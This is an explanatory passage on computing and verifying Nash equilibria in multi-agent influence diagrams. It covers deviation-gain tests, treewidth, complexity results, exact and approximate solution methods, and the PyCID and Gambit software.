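In *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, Sonu and Doshi (2012) apply the same idea to longer problems, in which players keep updating their beliefs about the world and each other. They store each player's policy as a small machine with a fixed number of internal states, and the player's observations move it between states. In every round, their method improves the machines one at a time, starting with the lowest level. The higher levels usually settle only after the lower ones have.

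In a standard test problem about two agents and a tiger behind a door, the method handled four levels in under an hour, while the best earlier method had managed two. The average reward rose from 11.34 at level 1 to 13.22 at level 4. The method converges, but it can stop at a local optimum, and Sonu and Doshi warn that the quality of the result is unpredictable.

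## Checking the result and knowing the cost

A search can stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium, for example because a player forgets or a program ignores a small difference. We can test any profile by calculating how much each player could gain by changing their whole strategy.

### Measuring the gain from deviating

The test takes three steps for each player i:

1. Turn every other player's decisions into chance nodes, using their policies as the probability tables.
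2. Find the strategy that gives player i the highest expected utility in the one-player diagram that remains.
3. Subtract player i's current expected utility.

The result is

gainᵢ = max over σᵢ: EUᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − EUᵢ(π).

The most a player can gain by changing strategy alone is never negative, because the player could keep the current strategy. The profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when this gain is zero for every player. Otherwise, the largest gain measures how far the profile is from equilibrium, and it should be reported with the range of payoffs. A gain of 0.25 kroner is large if payoffs vary by 1 krone, but trivial if they vary by hundreds.

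Suppose Ann and Ben both toss fair coins for every choice in their game. Ann wins 1/4 on average and could win 1/2 by placing two heads or two tails, so her gain is 1/4. Ben loses 1/4 on average whichever face he names, so his gain is 0. A test that changes only one policy at a time would give a gain of 0 for both players.

We need to compare only Ann's four pure plans, because a forgetful player never gains by randomising against fixed opponents. An absent-minded player can gain by randomising, so step 2 must also include a search over probabilities for the driver on the highway.

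### When testing single policies is enough

Testing one policy at a time is quicker, and it is enough to tell whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium if each player has only one decision. It is also enough for a player with sufficient recall, as long as the profile gives positive probability to every context that the player could bring about.

The second condition matters even if the player remembers everything. In the stop-or-go game, "stop, then 0" passes the test of single policies, but the full test shows a gain of 1.

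With sufficient recall, one ordered pass through the player's own decisions, starting from uniform policies, finds a best strategy, which is enough for the full test. For three visits, the pig breeder who keeps records needs only three updates, despite having more than four trillion pure plans. The breeder without records can't use this shortcut and would have to compare 64 plans for three visits, or nearly 17 million for twelve.

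### Treewidth

The time each calculation takes depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how tangled the graph is. Treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest cluster of the junction tree, when we choose the added edges to keep that cluster as small as possible.

In the pig example, the treewidth is two for any number of visits if no records are kept, but it grows with every visit if full records are kept. If every variable has two values, the table for the largest cluster has 8 rows at treewidth two and more than 268 million at treewidth 27.

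If we fix a limit on treewidth, we can calculate the expected utility of a given profile in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the diagram's size. Finding the best strategy can still be much harder.

### How hard the problems are

Complexity theory groups problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them or to check an answer. Seven of these classes are useful here:

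- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains questions for which a "no" has such a proof.
- PP contains questions about whether a randomised procedure answers "yes" more than half the time. Calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network is about this hard in general.
- NP^PP and coNP^PP are like NP and coNP, but the computer checking the proof also gets instant answers to questions in PP.
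- NEXPTIME is like NP, but the proof can be exponentially long, and so can the time needed to check it.
- PPAD contains search problems whose solution must exist because it lies at the end of a path with a known start, although the path may be extremely long.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. Fox and colleagues prove the following results for multi-agent influence diagrams.

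| Problem | In general | With bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can a player earn more than a given amount against fixed opponents? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is a given profile of policies a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does the game have a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies? | NEXPTIME-hard | – |
| Find a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies | PPAD-hard | – |

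For the first problem, a strategy with high enough expected utility proves a "yes" answer. Checking the proof requires calculating that expected utility, which is why the problem's complexity involves PP. Bounded treewidth makes the calculation fast, but there may still be too many strategies to try. If the player instead has few decisions with few observations each, there are few strategies to try. Only the probabilities are then hard to calculate, and the problem is PP-complete.

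For the second problem, we prove a "no" by naming a player and a better strategy for that player. This is why verifying an equilibrium can be hard even when we are given the profile.

The third question arises only when some player lacks sufficient recall, since otherwise the answer is always "yes". Even writing down an equilibrium can take exponential space. A decision with 30 two-valued observations has more than a billion contexts, and each needs its own entry.

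The last result holds because we can turn any game table into a diagram with one decision per player. Finding an equilibrium in a diagram is therefore at least as hard as finding one in a table.

### Games that are easy to solve

A game is easy to solve if it meets three conditions, as Fox and colleagues prove:

- It has sufficient information, so its relevance graph has no cycles.
- The number of observations at each decision stays below a fixed limit.
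- We can answer the best-response question in polynomial time.

We can then find a pure Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Sufficient information alone doesn't guarantee this. It lets us settle the decisions one at a time, but a single decision may have too many contexts to examine, or the probabilities may take too long to calculate.

A small treewidth solves both problems. A decision and its observations always share a cluster, so the treewidth limits the number of observations. The junction tree also makes each update fast. In practice, we can therefore look for an acyclic relevance graph and a small treewidth.

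In games with sufficient recall and bounded treewidth, linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if a mediator gives players their recommendations in stages. When Fox and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody knew whether this was also possible for a mediator who reveals complete plans at the start.

### Why a shared payoff can still be hard

A problem can be hard even when its treewidth is small if the decision makers cannot see one another's choices. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) prove in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* that, for diagrams with one shared payoff, it is NP-complete to decide whether any plan yields more than a given amount. This holds even if the treewidth is two, no variable has more than three values, and the graph has no loops when we ignore the arrowheads.

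The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether we can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. It constructs a diagram in which a hidden state starts as x, y or z with equal probability. Each number has its own decision, made without any information, that assigns the number to group X or group Y.

If a number goes into group X and the state is x, the state changes to z with probability 1 − 2^(−v), where v is the number divided by half the total of the list. Group Y has the same effect on state y. State z never changes, and the payoff is 1 if the final state is z and 0 otherwise. If s is the sum of the v's in group X, the expected payoff is

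1 − (2^(−s) + 2^(−(2 − s))) / 3.

This reaches its maximum of 2/3 only at s = 1, when the two groups have equal sums. A fast algorithm for finding the best plan would therefore solve every partition problem quickly.

Local policy iteration can get stuck. For example, the numbers 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 split evenly into 5 + 5 and 4 + 3 + 3. But if the current groups are 5 + 4 and 5 + 3 + 3, moving any one number makes the sums less equal, so the procedure stops. It misses the even split, though this loses less than 0.001 in expected payoff.

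In tests on random chains of decisions, Mauá and colleagues found that single policy updating usually came within 10% of the best payoff but sometimes fell short by as much as 70%.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff on every diagram, even with bounded treewidth, so none can always rule out bad results like these. The proof uses variables with many possible values. An earlier version of *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, by Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), shows that if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, we can get as close to the best payoff as we like in polynomial time, although a smaller error takes longer.

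### Finding the best plan by discarding partial plans

Mauá and colleagues also give an exact method, multiple policy updating. It builds up many partial plans together and discards those that cannot be part of a better plan than the rest, whereas single policy updating keeps one plan and improves it.

In one example, a fire station has three units. Sending a unit costs 1, and the operation pays 3.5 only if all three go. Sending everyone is therefore worth 0.5, and sending nobody is worth 0. If local policy iteration starts from fair coin tosses, sending the first unit adds 3.5 × 1/4 = 0.875 to the expected payoff but costs 1, so that unit stays. The others then have no reason to go, and the procedure stops at a payoff of 0.

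Multiple policy updating compares partial plans for the first two units. The table leaves out the cost of the third.

| Units 1 and 2 | If unit 3 goes | If unit 3 stays |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1.5 | −2 |
| One goes | −1 | −1 |
| Neither goes | 0 | 0 |

Sending one unit is worse than sending neither, whatever unit 3 does, so the method discards that option. It keeps the other two partial plans because each is better in one column. When it adds unit 3's decision, the best plan is to send everyone, which has a value of 0.5.

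If a decision has observations, the method first replaces it with a separate decision for each context. This raises the treewidth by at most three.

Mauá and colleagues tested the method on 1,620 random diagrams with a limit of 12 hours each. It solved about 96% of them, compared with 68% for an older method based on integer programming. The diagrams it solved had up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible plans, but it never kept more than about a million partial plans at once. It failed on the diagrams in which a decision and its observations had up to 64 combinations of values.

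The integer-programming approach has also improved since then, as in the 2026 formulation by Terho and colleagues.

### An upper limit from extra observations

If finding the best plan takes too long, we may still be able to show that a plan is close to the best. With a shared payoff, adding observations until the diagram is soluble gives an upper limit on the value of any plan, because the decision makers can always ignore the new information. In the pig example, Lauritzen and Nilsson found a limit of 732 kroner, so their plan worth 727 kroner is at most 5 kroner below the best.

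The limit's usefulness depends on which observations are added, because very informative ones can raise it far above anything the original decision makers could achieve.

Khaled and Hansen use such limits to decide which branches their branch-and-bound search can skip. For a robot that senses only nearby walls, the easier diagram also gives the robot its exact position. They report solving a ten-step maze with 10¹⁵⁶ possible plans in about 50 minutes. They also report solving random diagrams with up to 10¹⁵² plans and treewidths of up to 27.

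However, their proof that the search finds the best plan has a gap. To save time, the search merges positions where the decision maker remembers the same things, assuming they have the same value. For example, in the game where a player forgets how a coin landed and has to name the face from their own note, the search merges the two positions where the note reads "heads". But naming heads wins if the coin was heads and loses if it was tails, so the value of naming heads depends on the player's policy for writing the note. The search can therefore miss the best plan when forgotten information still matters, and the large numbers of plans do not show that its answers were optimal.

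### Why the limit fails when payoffs differ

Extra information can hurt a player if other players change their behaviour in response. Suppose a buyer can offer 4 for a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller can accept or refuse.

| Car | Value to the seller | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 8 |
| Bad | 0 | 2 |

If neither the buyer nor the seller knows the car's quality, the car is worth an average of 3 to the seller and 5 to the buyer. The buyer therefore offers 4 and the seller accepts. The seller gets 4, and the buyer gets 5 − 4 = 1 on average.

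Adding an information arc lets the seller know the quality, so the seller accepts 4 for a bad car but keeps a good one. Offering 4 would then give the buyer an average payoff of 1/2 × (2 − 4) = −1, so the buyer makes no offer. The seller keeps the car, which is worth 3 on average, and the buyer gets 0.

Both players are worse off. The seller's new payoff of 3 is not an upper limit for the original game, because the seller's payoff there was 4. The seller would do better by ignoring the information, but the buyer has no reason to believe that the seller will.

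The limit also holds in the deviation test, because that test keeps the other players' policies fixed. If the buyer always offers 4, an informed seller keeps good cars and sells bad ones, averaging (6 + 4)/2 = 5. An uninformed seller who gets 4 can therefore gain at most 1 by changing strategy. The true gain is 0, because refusing to sell would give only 3. When a player's exact best response is too hard to find, this method can show the player has little to gain.

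### Software

The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* is a Python library for drawing and solving influence diagrams. It computes optimal policies for one-player diagrams, and for diagrams with several players it computes pure and mixed Nash equilibria of the whole game (`get_ne`) or of one subgame (`get_ne_in_sg`), as well as subgame-perfect equilibria (`get_spe`). The "enumpure" solver searches only for pure equilibria, so it would find none in matching pennies.

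Hammond and colleagues describe the algorithm in an early version of PyCID, which adapts Koller and Milch's method of solving one group of decisions at a time. The program solves single decisions itself and passes larger groups to Gambit as game trees. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, a later release used Gambit's Python package to add support for mixed equilibria with any number of players.

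Gambit (2026) is a library for building and analysing finite games, as trees or tables. Its documentation for release 16.6.0 dates from March 2026. Gambit's Python package has several different equilibrium solvers. For example, `gnm_solve` follows a path from an easier game, as the continuation method does, while `liap_solve` minimises a function that is zero only at an equilibrium.

Gambit does not start from an influence diagram, so a large game may need splitting before Gambit can handle it. Gambit can also return a strategy that a forgetful player cannot carry out. If it solves the table form of Ann and Ben's game, it will return a mixed strategy in which Ann draws one plan for both coins, which she cannot do with a separate policy for each coin.
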